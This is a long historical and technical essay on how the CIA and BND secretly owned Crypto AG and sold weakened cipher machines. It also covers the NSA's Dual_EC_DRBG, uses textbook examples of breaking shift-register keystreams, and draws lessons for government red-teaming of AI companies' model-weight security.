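# Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG as precedents for intelligence agencies compromising what they vouch for

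## Why agencies that break codes also vouch for them

Signals intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain, intercept and decrypt communications. Both also protect their own side's communications, which includes telling other people what to trust. Their skill at finding weaknesses qualifies them for this work, but they may also want to exploit the weaknesses they find. Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a firewall used by a foreign ministry and an American bank. If the agency warns the manufacturer, the bank becomes safer but the agency loses a way into the ministry. If it keeps quiet, it can read the ministry's traffic while the bank goes on relying on a product the agency knows is weak.

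In two cases, intelligence agencies did more than keep quiet. The CIA and West Germany's BND secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to governments. The NSA promoted Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC for short), a random-number standard whose design could contain a secret trapdoor. Both cases matter now because the companies that build the most capable AI models need someone to test whether their defenses could keep out a hostile state, and the NSA is one of the few bodies equipped to do it.

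### Two missions, one set of skills

A flyer from the NSA (2019) describes the agency as home to "codemakers and codebreakers" with two interconnected missions. Signals intelligence gathers what adversaries want to keep secret. Cybersecurity, formerly called information assurance, protects American national security information and systems. The protective work includes producing the codes that secure weapons systems and setting common protocols for the armed forces, according to the NSA web page *Mission & Combat Support*.

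It makes sense to keep the two jobs close together because they require much of the same knowledge. Someone who designs a cipher to withstand a foreign agency has to know how that agency would attack it, and the people who know this best are professional codebreakers. The two jobs also overlap in what they discover. Lyngaas (2016), writing in the government technology magazine FCW, noted that one NSA directorate's mission included finding software flaws and the other's included exploiting them.

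For much of the twentieth century, agencies could both break codes and vouch for them with little conflict. *Nobody But Us*, Buchanan's history of the NSA's approach, gives the example of two Second World War cipher machines. Germany used Enigma and the United States used SIGABA, so the Allies could break Enigma without weakening SIGABA. Today governments run the same operating systems as their adversaries, and everyone's messages pass through the same routers, encrypted with the same few ciphers.

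Shared technology also makes it harder for an agency to fix flaws on its own side in secret. The President's Review Group, five advisers whom Barack Obama appointed after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, noted that when the military ran its own equipment, it could order its own people to fix a flaw secretly. A flaw in civilian software needs a patch that reaches many owners, which also alerts the adversary. The group concluded that the two missions now "conflict more fundamentally than before". It feared that staff who had found a way into a system might resist a patch that would shut them out. It also saw an imbalance in the bureaucracy, because successful interception gives senior managers new intelligence while successful defence produces nothing to show them.

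The group recommended moving the defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. It accepted that experts learn from doing both kinds of work, but thought they could keep collaborating across the two agencies. Emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016) recounts that Obama did not take the advice. In 2016 the NSA instead merged the two sides. The directorate's head, Curtis Dukes, promised in CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense* that "the mission will continue". The NSA's web page *Mission Is Just The Beginning* now lists "combined defense and offense operations" among the services its cybersecurity side offers.

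Both countries acknowledge that they may keep some flaws secret. GCHQ's defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), stated in 2018 that "we do not disclose every vulnerability we find". Its technical director, Ian Levy, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that disclosure was the default and that an exception needed a very good reason. The U.S. Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) also favors disclosure, except where there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. An outsider who relies on a product cannot know whether an exception covers it.

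### What a cipher depends on

A cipher is a method for scrambling a message so that only the intended reader can unscramble it. A key is the secret value that determines which of the many possible scramblings the sender uses. Cryptographers generally publish the method and hide only the key, so that other experts can look for mistakes in the method. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, call a system strong if an attacker can do no better than try every possible key.

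Many cipher machines produce a keystream, a sequence of symbols that the machine combines with the message one symbol at a time. For example, if the letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, a machine can encrypt MEET with the keystream 7, 20, 3, 11 by adding each number to the matching letter, starting again at A after Z. The result is TYHE. The recipient, who has the same keystream, subtracts it to recover MEET. An eavesdropper who sees only TYHE learns only the message's length, since the keystream 1, 5, 19, 15 would have turned STOP into the same four letters.

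That protection holds only while the keystream is unpredictable and the sender never reuses it. If two messages share a keystream, an eavesdropper can subtract one scrambled text from the other. This cancels the keystream and leaves the difference between the two original messages, from which a patient analyst can often recover both. Kostyuk and Landau recount that Soviet cipher clerks reused keys during the Second World War, which let the NSA break the messages a decade later.

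A truly random keystream as long as all the traffic is impractical for most users, so a machine computes the keystream from a short key. Modern software similarly needs a constant supply of fresh keys, which it gets from a random-number generator. Physical sources of randomness are too slow for the volume, so the generator takes a short random starting value, the seed, and computes a much longer run of numbers from it. Anyone without the seed would find it practically impossible to tell a good generator's output from real randomness.

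An excellent cipher doesn't protect a message if the generator that made its key is poor. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. But if the generator could only have started from one of 2³² seeds (about 4.3 billion), an attacker can run the same generator on each seed and have every candidate key within seconds, without finding any weakness in the cipher.

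A careful outsider might notice that a sabotaged generator uses only a small set of seeds. A saboteur can do better with a generator whose numbers pass every statistical test but are predictable to whoever holds a secret about how it works. Heninger's *A History of Cryptographic Backdoors* lists a flawed generator among the ways to subvert cryptography, along with choosing fixed parameters that encode a secret. Dual EC could combine both methods.

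### Backdoors and "nobody but us"

A backdoor is a deliberate hidden weakness that gives those who know of it access that others lack. Kostyuk and Landau compare it to a key under a doormat. The usual objection is that outsiders can find a backdoor too, just as a burglar can find the key.

NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", is the belief that only the agency holding a weakness can exploit it. Buchanan describes a policy under which the United States tries to secure communications against every form of interception except those so complex or inaccessible that it alone can use them. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness that takes "four acres of Cray" supercomputers to exploit. He argued that the NSA has no legal or ethical duty to get such a weakness patched.

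Hayden's version of NOBUS depends on having more computers than anyone else, while another relies on a secret. In *Nobody but us*, a message to a security mailing list, Aitel (2014), a former NSA scientist, put "keys only we have" first in a list of ways to achieve NOBUS, with the constants in Dual EC as a prime example. If the mathematics holds, a rival without the secret cannot exploit the weakness, however many computers it has.

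An agency's advantage in computing power shrinks as computers get cheaper. In the 1990s American export rules led software makers to ship deliberately weakened encryption abroad, which a large government could break but the public, at the time, could not. Part of its security depended on the difficulty of factoring a 512-bit number, which Heninger says was first done publicly in 1999. By 2015 anyone could do it in three to four hours for $75 of rented computing. The rules had loosened in 2000, but software makers had kept the weak options for compatibility, and attacks exploiting them worked on 10 to 25 per cent of popular websites. An advantage that depends on a secret lasts longer, but someone may steal the secret or replace it with one of their own, as an unknown party did in firewalls from the American company Juniper.

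An essay on the legal site Lawfare defends the concept of exclusive access against examples of this kind. According to the essay, each failure shows only that one particular scheme was flawed, and the proper technical question is how long exclusive access will last for a given system. This seems right, but it is unclear who can answer that question. Buchanan, who thinks the approach served the NSA well for years and is now under serious stress, asks how an agency can establish that another state has not developed the same method. The users who bear the risk cannot even consider the question, because nobody has told them that the weakness exists.

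### Four ways of vouching

Vouching means giving others grounds to trust a product, a standard or an organisation. An agency can vouch by selling, standardising, certifying or testing, and each method requires the trusting party to take something different on faith.

A foreign ministry that buys a cipher machine can check that the output looks like noise, but this does not show whether the designer knows a shortcut for breaking the cipher. Governments that buy their ciphers abroad often do so because they have few people who could find such a shortcut in the design. They also cannot easily find out who owns the seller, which mattered more for Crypto AG's customers.

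A standard is a published specification that many manufacturers follow so that their products work together. In the United States, a civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes cryptographic standards, which companies in other countries also adopt. The NSA became involved in 1973, when NIST, then under an older name, asked for proposals for a cipher. NIST had no cryptographer on its staff, so the NSA evaluated the submissions. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made NIST responsible for standards on federal computer systems but told it to use the NSA for "technical advice and assistance". A 1989 memorandum between the two agencies set up a working group with three members from each. Disputes could go up to the secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and Kostyuk and Landau think Defense was extremely likely to win them.

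Anyone can read a standard, which makes it look safer than a sealed machine, but readers cannot check why the drafter chose a particular constant. Heninger mentions the usual reassurance, "nothing up my sleeve" numbers, which a designer takes from an obvious source, such as the digits of pi, to leave no room for a hidden choice. A constant without such a source may be innocent, or it may have a secret counterpart that the drafter knows.

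In certification, an examiner tests a product against a standard and issues a certificate if it conforms. The buyer cannot repeat the test and, more seriously, cannot learn from it whether the standard itself is secure, since a product that faithfully implements a backdoored standard will pass. Buchanan argues that the NSA exploited this with Dual EC, using the American government's credibility to spread encryption that the agency could break. He adds that Russia or Iran would almost certainly not have enjoyed the same trust.

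An assessor may also test a whole organisation, usually by attacking it with permission, and the attackers are called a red team. The organisation can read the red team's report and repair every flaw in it, but it cannot check that the report is complete. A suspicious outsider can take a cipher machine apart or study a published standard years later, but a test of an organisation leaves little behind except the assessor's own account. The organisation has its logs and can hire a second team, which may or may not find a flaw the first team omitted, but neither would show that the first team had noticed the flaw and left it out.

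### Model weights and the attackers who want them

The thing most worth stealing from an AI company is the file containing its model weights, the enormous set of numbers that the company adjusts during training, at great expense, until the model's output is useful. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable computers can run the model. The company cannot recall a stolen copy or solve the problem by issuing new weights, as a bank can replace a lost key, and the thief can retrain the model to remove the company's restrictions.

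States have an obvious motive to steal a model, since doing so saves the time and money of making one. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives some evidence of what that saving is worth. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of sending American models millions of requests and training their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. They report that this made development much faster and training cheaper, and they think the Chinese government was probably aware. Distillation is not theft of weights, because the distiller sees only the model's answers, while a thief with the weights would have the model itself.

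OpenAI and Anthropic probably could not stop a state from stealing their model weights. RAND, a research institute, grades the protection of weights on a five-level scale. At level three, a company can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop hackers working for a state. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the newspaper's account, in which two unnamed people put both companies at or just below level three. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below that level.

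To find out how a state would attack it, a company needs testers who can behave like one. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), explains why private firms struggle to supply them. Some government red teams draw on classified intelligence about how Chinese and Russian hackers operate, and can imitate methods that a private tester may never have seen. They can also take longer. CISA's red team once spent eight months on a single federal agency, whereas private engagements typically last two or three months. The RAND researchers took that figure from several providers' websites, so it is probably only a rough guide. The NSA runs such tests itself and certifies the military's red teams.

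Government testers are scarce, however. Mitch and colleagues report problems with staffing and retention, as well as cuts to CISA's team in 2025. They also expect some AI companies to hesitate to let a government team in, out of concern for trade secrets and customers' data or fear that the flaws it finds will lead to closer regulation. Crypto AG and Dual EC give companies another reason to hesitate, because a team that spends months learning how a foreign state could reach the weights also learns how its own government could.

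## How the CIA and BND came to own Crypto AG

Governments that bought cipher machines from Crypto AG thought they were avoiding dependence on a powerful state. Few could judge a cipher, so they chose based on who was selling it. Egypt or India could assume that an American supplier would cooperate with the NSA and a Soviet one with Moscow. Switzerland belonged to neither alliance, and according to *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020), the operation exploited Switzerland's reputation for "neutrality and technical excellence".

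Switzerland also suited the seller, Boris Hagelin. A Russian-born Swede, he became rich in the Second World War, when the US Army adopted one of his machines, the M-209, and American factories made about 140,000 of them. After the war, Swedish intelligence objected when he wanted to sell to Indonesia, Turkey and Egypt, and Swedish taxes were high, so he moved the business to Zug, where Crypto AG opened in 1952. According to Crypto Museum's *Crypto AG*, the firm could supply most of the world from there with virtually no restrictions.

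A country's neutrality does not guarantee who owns the companies based there. The CIA owned Crypto AG through a holding company in Liechtenstein. Around 2000, when journalists were asking about American influence, Crypto AG's chief executive, Armin Huber, argued that ownership by this holding company, which he described as impenetrable, made outside involvement impossible.

### The evidence

Most of what the public knows about the ownership comes from the two agencies' secret internal histories. The most important is a top-secret CIA account from 2004, *MINERVA, a History*, named after the agency's codename for the company. According to Kompa, Müller and colleagues, the German journalist Peter F. Müller came across it while researching a documentary about the BND. Greg Miller of the Washington Post also obtained the CIA history, and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained a similar account by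 the BND, according to NPR. They published their findings with Swiss television in February 2020. A few historians worked with them, as did the two researchers behind Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the fullest public account. The museum will not release the CIA history because it names people.

These papers are good evidence that the agencies owned the firm, because the CIA's and the BND's accounts of the purchase agree even though the two agencies later quarrelled. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), also found that foreign intelligence services had owned it. The papers are weaker evidence of how well the operation worked, since the CIA's historian was describing a CIA success with figures that outsiders cannot check. The German papers date from 2008 to 2012, long after the BND had left, and a former officer wrote at least one of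 them. The CIA history also gives 1979 as the year that Peter Jenks, an NSA mathematician, died, but he left the agency that year and lived until 1989.

The evidence for the 1950s is better, and it is public. In 2014 the NSA released more than 7,600 documents from the career of William Friedman, its first chief cryptologist and a friend of Hagelin's. They include letters and trip reports that Friedman wrote at the time, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. But the NSA blacked out many passages, and the National Security Archive (2020), which publishes declassified American records, notes that the redacted documents leave unclear how the agency limited the machines' security. The correspondence also ends too early to show who bought the company. Evidence is missing from Hagelin's side too, because in 1982 the CIA searched his study, with his consent, and removed anything that linked him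 to Friedman or American intelligence.

### An understanding between friends

In January 1950 Hagelin was working on a new machine, the CX-52, that American codebreakers did not expect to be able to break. Friedman proposed that Hagelin sell only "readable" machines, meaning ones the Americans could break, and let the CIA control sales of the new model. Hagelin would receive $700,000 and move to the United States. A committee overseeing the NSA's predecessor turned the plan down because its members did not trust Hagelin, and it rejected a revised version in 1951. Hagelin behaved as if he had a deal anyway, passing on details of his customers and, in 1952, sending Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine.

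Nobody wrote the agreement down, so historians date it differently. Crypto Museum dates it to 1951, and *Operation Rubicon*, an article for general readers by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, to 1953. The National Security Archive dates it to February 1955, when Friedman took an officially authorised proposal to Zug and Hagelin promptly accepted it. The terms most likely became firmer with each visit. One term, from 1953, gave the United States the first chance to buy the company when Hagelin retired.

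Friedman's report of a 1957 visit describes a plan to sort customers into three grades. Countries aligned with the West would get the strongest encryption. Friendly neutral countries, possibly including Finland, would get weaker encryption. The lowest grade was for countries that were of "doubtful orientation" or leaned toward the Soviet Union, including India, Indonesia and Egypt. Secret marks on the instruction booklets would show each one's grade.

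The Americans were relying on an unwritten promise from Hagelin that was costing him sales. Siemens, the German electronics company, had made no such promise and was selling advanced cipher equipment to Egypt, Yugoslavia and India. In 1956 Hagelin complained to Friedman that it was "no fun" to lose business this way. Unsold CX-52s piled up, and in 1957 he secretly began selling them to countries on the forbidden list, including 347 machines that year.

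### From a paid licence to a purchase

The NSA abruptly withdrew from the negotiations in May 1958 and handed its files to the CIA. The CIA planned to buy Crypto AG for $2 million, but accountants valued the company at less, and the NSA, whose consent the CIA needed, opted out again in October 1959. The CIA settled for a written licence, which Hagelin signed on 10 November 1960. He remained the owner and could sell anything to NATO countries, Switzerland and Sweden, while a chart set out what he could sell to everyone else. In return he received $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant, which came to at least $975,000 over the first five years.

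The CIA at first paid Hagelin to withhold strong machines, but later began paying him to spread weak ones. Under a stricter agreement in 1963, he received $10,000 a year towards selling in countries that might be unprofitable but where the NSA wanted machines it could break in use. Crypto AG also began moving from mechanical to electronic machines, and the NSA designed the cipher for its first electronic model. The firm could then advertise a modern product worldwide without having to withhold it from anyone.

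In January 1967, when Hagelin was 74, an official of the French cipher bureau offered to buy Crypto AG for France and West Germany. Hagelin told the CIA, but the Americans took more than two years to decide what to do. According to Dobson and her colleagues, the NSA saw little need to own the company because its customers used their machines so carelessly, while the CIA expected them to become more careful. Neither agency wanted the French involved. In 1969 the Americans agreed to buy the firm in equal partnership with the BND, with Siemens as the visible owner.

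Siemens backed out that December. The BND could not cover its half of the price from its own budget and did not want to explain the purchase to politicians. Horst Ehmke, who coordinated intelligence for the West German chancellor, was delighted by the idea and raised the money.

Hagelin sold the company on 4 June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs, paid in three instalments. Eight days later, under a memorandum between the agencies, the BND transferred half the shares to the CIA. Crypto Museum converts the price to about $7 million, while the magazine Coffee or Die puts it at $5.75 million. A dollar was worth about 4.3 francs in 1970, so 25 million francs was about $5.8 million. The Germans had earlier spoken of paying 25 to 30 million francs, and 30 million would have been about $7 million. Hagelin therefore probably received the $5.75 million, and the $7 million was probably the agencies'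 budget.

The agencies hid behind several layers of intermediaries, each of which knew only the next one. Crypto AG belonged to its Liechtenstein holding company, which was owned through bearer shares, meaning that whoever physically held the shares owned them. Marxer and Goop, a Liechtenstein law firm, provided the public owner. The lawyers believed the real owner was Deutsche Treuhand, a German trust company that is now part of KPMG. Deutsche Treuhand thought it was acting for the West German government's property administration, which was a cover for the BND. The BND passed on the CIA's half without telling any of the intermediaries.

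The partners also prepared a fallback story. If anyone proved that Hagelin no longer owned the firm, Siemens could pretend to own it. This would have been believable because Siemens openly gave Crypto AG technical advice.

### Who ran the company, and who knew

The two agencies set policy at regular conferences that were, in effect, secret board meetings. Representatives of a German trust company voted most of the shares for them, so Crypto AG's official board did not have to know who was giving the orders. Dobson writes that the CIA wanted neither the board nor the staff to know about the sale.

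Someone inside the company had to know who owned it, however. Sture Nyberg, chief executive until 1975, had run the business for years under Hagelin and knew about the new owners. His successor, Heinz Wagner, came from Siemens with no experience of ciphers, took a course at the NSA in autumn 1975 and ran the firm until the end of 1988. A head of research was harder to find because the CIA and the BND kept rejecting each other's candidates. They eventually agreed on a Siemens engineer, who could not cope with the secrecy.

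The agencies' most useful recruit was Kjell Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor who became the company's scientific adviser around 1980 and stayed for 15 years. He reported to the chief executive and knowingly worked with both agencies, but he refused to design a machine they could break if he did not want them to read that customer's messages. He also insisted on sharing the technical secrets with Swedish intelligence, which had helped to recruit him.

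It is less clear who else knew. Dobson names Hagelin's son Bo as one of three people who knew at the start, whereas Crypto Museum reports that his father and the agencies kept the sale from him because the CIA feared he would expose it. The second version seems more likely, as father and son were barely speaking. Bo, who sold machines in the Americas, had helped keep the United States informed about the company's sales in the 1950s, so he may have known about the old understanding but not the new owners. He died in a car crash in November 1970. The CIA's account describes Peter Frutiger, head of research until 1977, as a disloyal employee who kept repairing weak ciphers. But in 2020 he told a Swiss newspaper that he had knowingly cooperated with American intelligence and had left for reasons of conscience.

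The American and German agencies used separate routes to get their ciphers into the machines. NSA mathematicians designed the American ciphers and passed them to Crypto AG through a CIA cover company called Intercom Associates. From 1974 some designs went through Motorola, which built the NSA's cipher into the microprocessor of a new model. Motorola's chief executive learned that the designs came from the CIA and NSA, but the agencies let him believe that Siemens owned Crypto AG. The American government promised to cover any of Motorola's losses on the project. The BND's codebreaking office, the ZfCh, worked through the advisory board that Siemens provided. Siemens also designed a portable machine, supplied teleprinters and collected a 5 per cent licence fee.

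Most of the staff believed they were making good machines for an independent Swiss company. Some engineers grew suspicious when managers replaced their ciphers with weaker ones from outside. Salesmen were in more danger if the scheme was discovered, because they travelled to countries such as Iran to sell and service the machines. Few of them knew what a hostile government might accuse them of.

Crypto AG made money for both owners. Sales more than tripled between 1970 and 1975, and by about 1980 the company had $20 million in cash. The BND spent much of its share on other secret operations. The CIA's historian, quoted in The Daily Beast, wrote that foreign governments were "paying good money to the U.S. and West Germany" to have their secrets read. In 1987 the company made no profit for the first time, though it continued to provide intelligence.

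### What the agencies could read

By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 per cent of the enciphered messages it intercepted. It estimated that without Crypto AG the figure would have been 29 per cent or less. The effect of controlling the manufacturer is clearer in figures from about 1980. The NSA could read 96 per cent of the messages it intercepted from electronic machines that the agencies had influenced, but only about 7 per cent from the newest machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor outside their control. Some of that difference may be because Gretag's customers were more careful.

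The NSA had some reason for its early doubts, though, because it was also reading 82 per cent of messages from the older mechanical Hagelin machines, including models that predated any arrangement between the agencies and Hagelin. Owning the company mattered most when customers replaced those machines with electronic ones, because their messages might otherwise have become unreadable.

The best intelligence came from Iran. In 1988 the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, between 80 and 90 per cent of the country's total. Iran had kept buying from Crypto AG after its 1979 revolution, even though the new government regarded the United States as an enemy. When American forces invaded Panama in 1989, decrypted messages revealed that its ruler, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy. Dobson and colleagues write that the machines also supplied intelligence on the Camp David peace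 talks of 1978, the Iranian hostage crisis and the 1986 bombing of a Berlin discotheque. They also list the Suez crisis of 1956, which must fall in the period of Hagelin's informal understanding. It is less clear how far any of this intelligence changed what governments did.

During the Falklands War of 1982, the NSA could break the Crypto AG machines that Argentina relied on, but it refused to help its British allies. According to Crypto Museum, the Dutch navy shared what it knew instead, and GCHQ then broke the ciphers itself.

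In the 1970s, six South American dictatorships used rigged Crypto AG machines to coordinate Operation Condor, their joint campaign to hunt down opponents. Dobson writes that the CIA and BND learned a great deal about the killings and did not act. Acting could have exposed the source of the intelligence, but the agencies' reasons remain unknown.

### How many countries bought the machines

Estimates of the number of customers range from "over sixty" to more than 120, partly because people count different things. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring use the lower number for countries that bought Crypto AG machines. Crypto Museum found 62 states and the United Nations named as targets in the leaked papers, and thinks the real list is longer. TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* says the company supplied some 120 countries between the Second World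 War and the start of this century. That period includes two decades before the purchase, and the customers included countries such as Sweden that were allowed secure machines.

The firm therefore probably supplied about 120 countries over its lifetime, while the agencies targeted at least 62. Some recent accounts give more targets. *Code Wars*, a German podcast from October 2026, reports that the agencies listened to 100 states, and an event notice from visitBerlin gives a figure of more than 120. The notice mentions newly available BND files, so the higher numbers may rest on new evidence, or they may simply include every customer.

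The Soviet Union and China, the two countries whose communications the United States most wanted to read, never bought from Crypto AG. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Romania appear among the targets, but the company began trying to sell to the former Soviet bloc only after the bloc had broken up. Crypto AG mainly exposed countries, many of them in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, that had to buy their ciphers abroad.

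Changing suppliers often did not help customers who became suspicious of Crypto AG. Egypt eventually turned to Mils Electronic in Austria, another neutral country, without knowing that Western intelligence controlled that company too. The CIA also owned Omnisec, another Swiss manufacturer. Gretag refused to cooperate, so the agencies tried to keep customers away from it by cutting Crypto AG's prices and running smear campaigns.

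### The partners fall out

The partners' most serious disagreement was about their own allies. Under the original terms, all NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland could buy secure machines. The NSA wanted to sell everyone machines whose messages it could read, and it kept removing countries from the protected list. By the late 1980s its targets included the NATO members Belgium, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Turkey. The BND wanted Crypto AG to make two versions of each cipher, a secure one for allies and a readable one for everyone else. Dobson notes that German intelligence chiefs repeatedly expressed moral qualms but carried on. The NSA was also keener than the Germans to sell to some Soviet-bloc countries.

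The partners did not fully trust each other. They exchanged intercepted messages, but each broke them separately and kept its methods to itself. In 1972 the NSA refused to tell the Germans how to break the H-460, a machine their company was selling, because the design dated from before the purchase. The next year the Germans discovered that the Americans had been briefing GCHQ about the operation without telling them.

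After reunification in 1990, Germany's government was working towards closer European union, which made spying on Italy and Greece awkward. Crypto AG also now needed money from its owners, and the BND had little to spare. Then, in March 1992, Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the firm's salesmen, and held him for nine months. His bail was $1 million. The CIA agreed to pay half, but the White House overruled it the next day, and the BND had to pay the full amount.

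Dobson considers the turn towards Europe the main reason Germany left, while Crypto Museum treats the Bühler affair as the turning point. The two explanations are compatible, since European policy made the operation harder to justify and Bühler, who began talking to the press after his release, made public exposure much more likely. In May 1993 the BND's president told the CIA's director that the partnership would have to change. The two sides agreed terms in December, and on 30 June 1994 the CIA became the sole owner, paying $17.1 million for the German shares.

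The agencies still disagree about whether the CIA honoured the settlement, which entitled Germany to keep receiving intelligence from the operation. The CIA says it did. A BND officer maintained that the Americans changed some of the ciphers so that the Germans could no longer read them, and that only help from Swedish intelligence kept the BND from losing access. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because each comes from the agency it favours.

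Widman, the company's mathematician, also worried about the change. He thought joint ownership had kept the partners honest, and he wondered who would now decide which customers received secure machines. He retired in January 1995 with a CIA medal.

The CIA kept the firm for another 24 years, but the firm became less valuable because strong published ciphers were available to anyone and customers increasingly used software instead of special machines. The CIA also had trouble getting money to the company because Switzerland was tightening its controls on money laundering under pressure from the United States.

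The firm sold its buildings in 2017, and the CIA disposed of the rest in 2018. A group of managers bought the part that served Swiss customers. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur who may not have known about the CIA's involvement, bought the international business and the name. What remained of the old Crypto AG went into liquidation in October 2019, four months before the press revealed who had owned it.

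## How Crypto AG's machines were weakened and how it came out

Crypto AG's weakened machines worked properly in every way a customer would notice. They encrypted and decrypted messages and kept out most eavesdroppers. But their ciphers were easier to break than customers believed, for a codebreaker who knew where to start and had enough computing power. The NSA still had to intercept and solve each message. The Washington Post reported that the rigging cut some codebreaking steps from months to seconds, in a passage quoted by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services.

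In 1998 the journalist Wayne Madsen described a cruder method, in which the machines sent their secret keys along with the messages. Crypto Museum knows of only one machine that did this, a voice encryptor called the CSE-280, which hid the key in the signal at the start of each transmission.

### From weak settings to weak designs

Hagelin's mechanical machines made their keystream with rotating wheels, and the customer set the pins on each wheel. Some settings were secure and others were easy to break, which is why Friedman had disliked the machines in the 1930s. This was useful to a codebreaking agency because a supplier could sell every customer the same machine and give only some of them good advice about setting it.

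On the CX-52, customers could also change the wheels. In a much simpler machine with two wheels, one of 5 positions and one of 7, the wheels return to their starting positions together after 35 steps. Larger wheels of 6 and 8 positions do so after only 24 steps, because 24 is the smallest number that both 6 and 8 divide. The keystream then repeats, and an eavesdropper can subtract one stretch of the message from another, as if the sender had reused a key.

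After 1963 the NSA and CIA agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different instructions for secure use. Some older machines were already weak. Hackaday's *Project Rubicon* (2020) recounts that three researchers, including the Unix pioneers Dennis Ritchie and Robert Morris, worked out a statistical attack on the wartime M-209 that needed about 2,500 characters of a message.

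When advice was not enough, Hagelin changed what he sold. He stopped advertising the CX-52 south of the Mexican border. He also persuaded Brazil to exchange a version that used random tape, which is unbreakable if used correctly, for one whose messages the NSA could read.

In 1965 NSA mathematician Peter Jenks found a way to weaken the CX-52 while appearing to strengthen it. Customers could accidentally set the original machine to repeat after a short cycle. Jenks lengthened the cycle, but with a motion that only seemed random and that he could predict. Crypto AG advertised the result, the CX-52M, as more secure, and customers ordered it in quantity. Hagelin knew about the trick and said nothing. Jenks then applied the same idea to electronic machines, starting with the H-460.

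### How a keystream can look random and still be weak

The electronic machines produced their keystream with shift registers. A shift register is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and the starting contents are the key. At every step the machine outputs the leftmost bit, moves the others one place left and fills the gap on the right with the sum of certain cells, counting 1 + 1 as 0.

For example, a four-cell register might start at 1000 and add its first two cells to make each new bit. It would produce 100010011010111 before repeating. These 15 bits are very evenly mixed, with eight ones and seven zeros, and every group of four bits except 0000 appears exactly once if the sequence is written in a circle. But the sixteenth bit of the message gets the same keystream bit as the first. A 16-cell register can produce at most 65,535 bits before repeating, enough for about 13,000 teleprinter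 characters, or roughly 2,000 words.

A longer register solves the repetition but is still easy to break. Suppose an eavesdropper correctly guesses the opening words of a message, perhaps a standard greeting, and subtracts them to get the first eight bits of keystream, 10001001. The eavesdropper knows the register has four cells but not which ones the machine adds together. When the machine made the fifth bit, the cells held 1000. That bit is 1, so the sum must include the first cell. The cells then held 0001, and the next bit is 0, so the sum leaves out the fourth cell. The next two bits show in the same way that the sum leaves out the third cell and includes the second. The eavesdropper now has the whole rule and can calculate the rest of the keystream.

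The same algebra works on a register of any length and needs only twice as many known bits as there are cells. A 60-cell register has about 10¹⁸ possible keys, and a computer testing a million a second would take more than 36,000 years to try them all. With 120 known bits, or 24 teleprinter characters, the algebra solves it almost at once.

Designers block this attack by combining several registers in a more complicated way, but a saboteur can hide a better weakness in how they are combined. Suppose a machine has three registers, A, B and C, of 19, 20 and 21 cells. At each step it outputs the bit from A if C's bit is 1, and the bit from B if C's bit is 0. The output is evenly balanced between 0s and 1s and goes a very long time without repeating. However, it matches A about three-quarters of the time, because it copies A on half the steps and agrees with it by chance on half of the others.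 A codebreaker with a few hundred bits of known keystream can test the settings of A alone, looking for a three-quarters match, then do the same for B and finally find C. That takes at most 3.7 million trials, or about four seconds at the same speed, even though the key is 60 bits long.

The agencies' real designs were more elaborate than these. In a comment under *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (Schneier, 2020), the cryptographer quotes the Post's explanation that a circuit could seem to produce endless random characters while repeating often enough for the NSA to solve it. He thinks the obvious way to weaken later machines was to reduce the number of keys actually used, in a way that was hard to notice.

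### Why a buyer's tests gave false comfort

According to the CIA history, a hidden weakness had to pass the statistical tests a customer would normally run and, if someone found it anyway, look like a mistake in building or using the machine.

The first requirement was easy to meet because such tests measure only whether the output looks random. They count ones and zeros, search for repeated patterns and compare the results with what chance would produce. The three-register machine above would pass most of them. A careful buyer could therefore run the available tests, get good results and become more confident in a cipher that the NSA could break.

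Swiss specialists could not determine whether Crypto AG's machines had been weakened, even after someone told them what to look for. In 1977 the company's former head of research told the federal police that American and German intelligence owned the firm and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The army's signals office recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. It had found that the circuits did not match the description in the user's manual, but either sabotage or a carelessly written manual could explain the mismatch.

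Any sufficiently good codebreaker could find and exploit a weak Crypto AG cipher, whereas only someone who knows a secret number can use the backdoor in Dual EC. In April 2020 the Dutch professor Bart Jacobs revealed that Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France had an intelligence alliance called Maximator, through which they too broke the firm's ciphers. Some customers also found the flaws.

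### Engineers and customers who noticed

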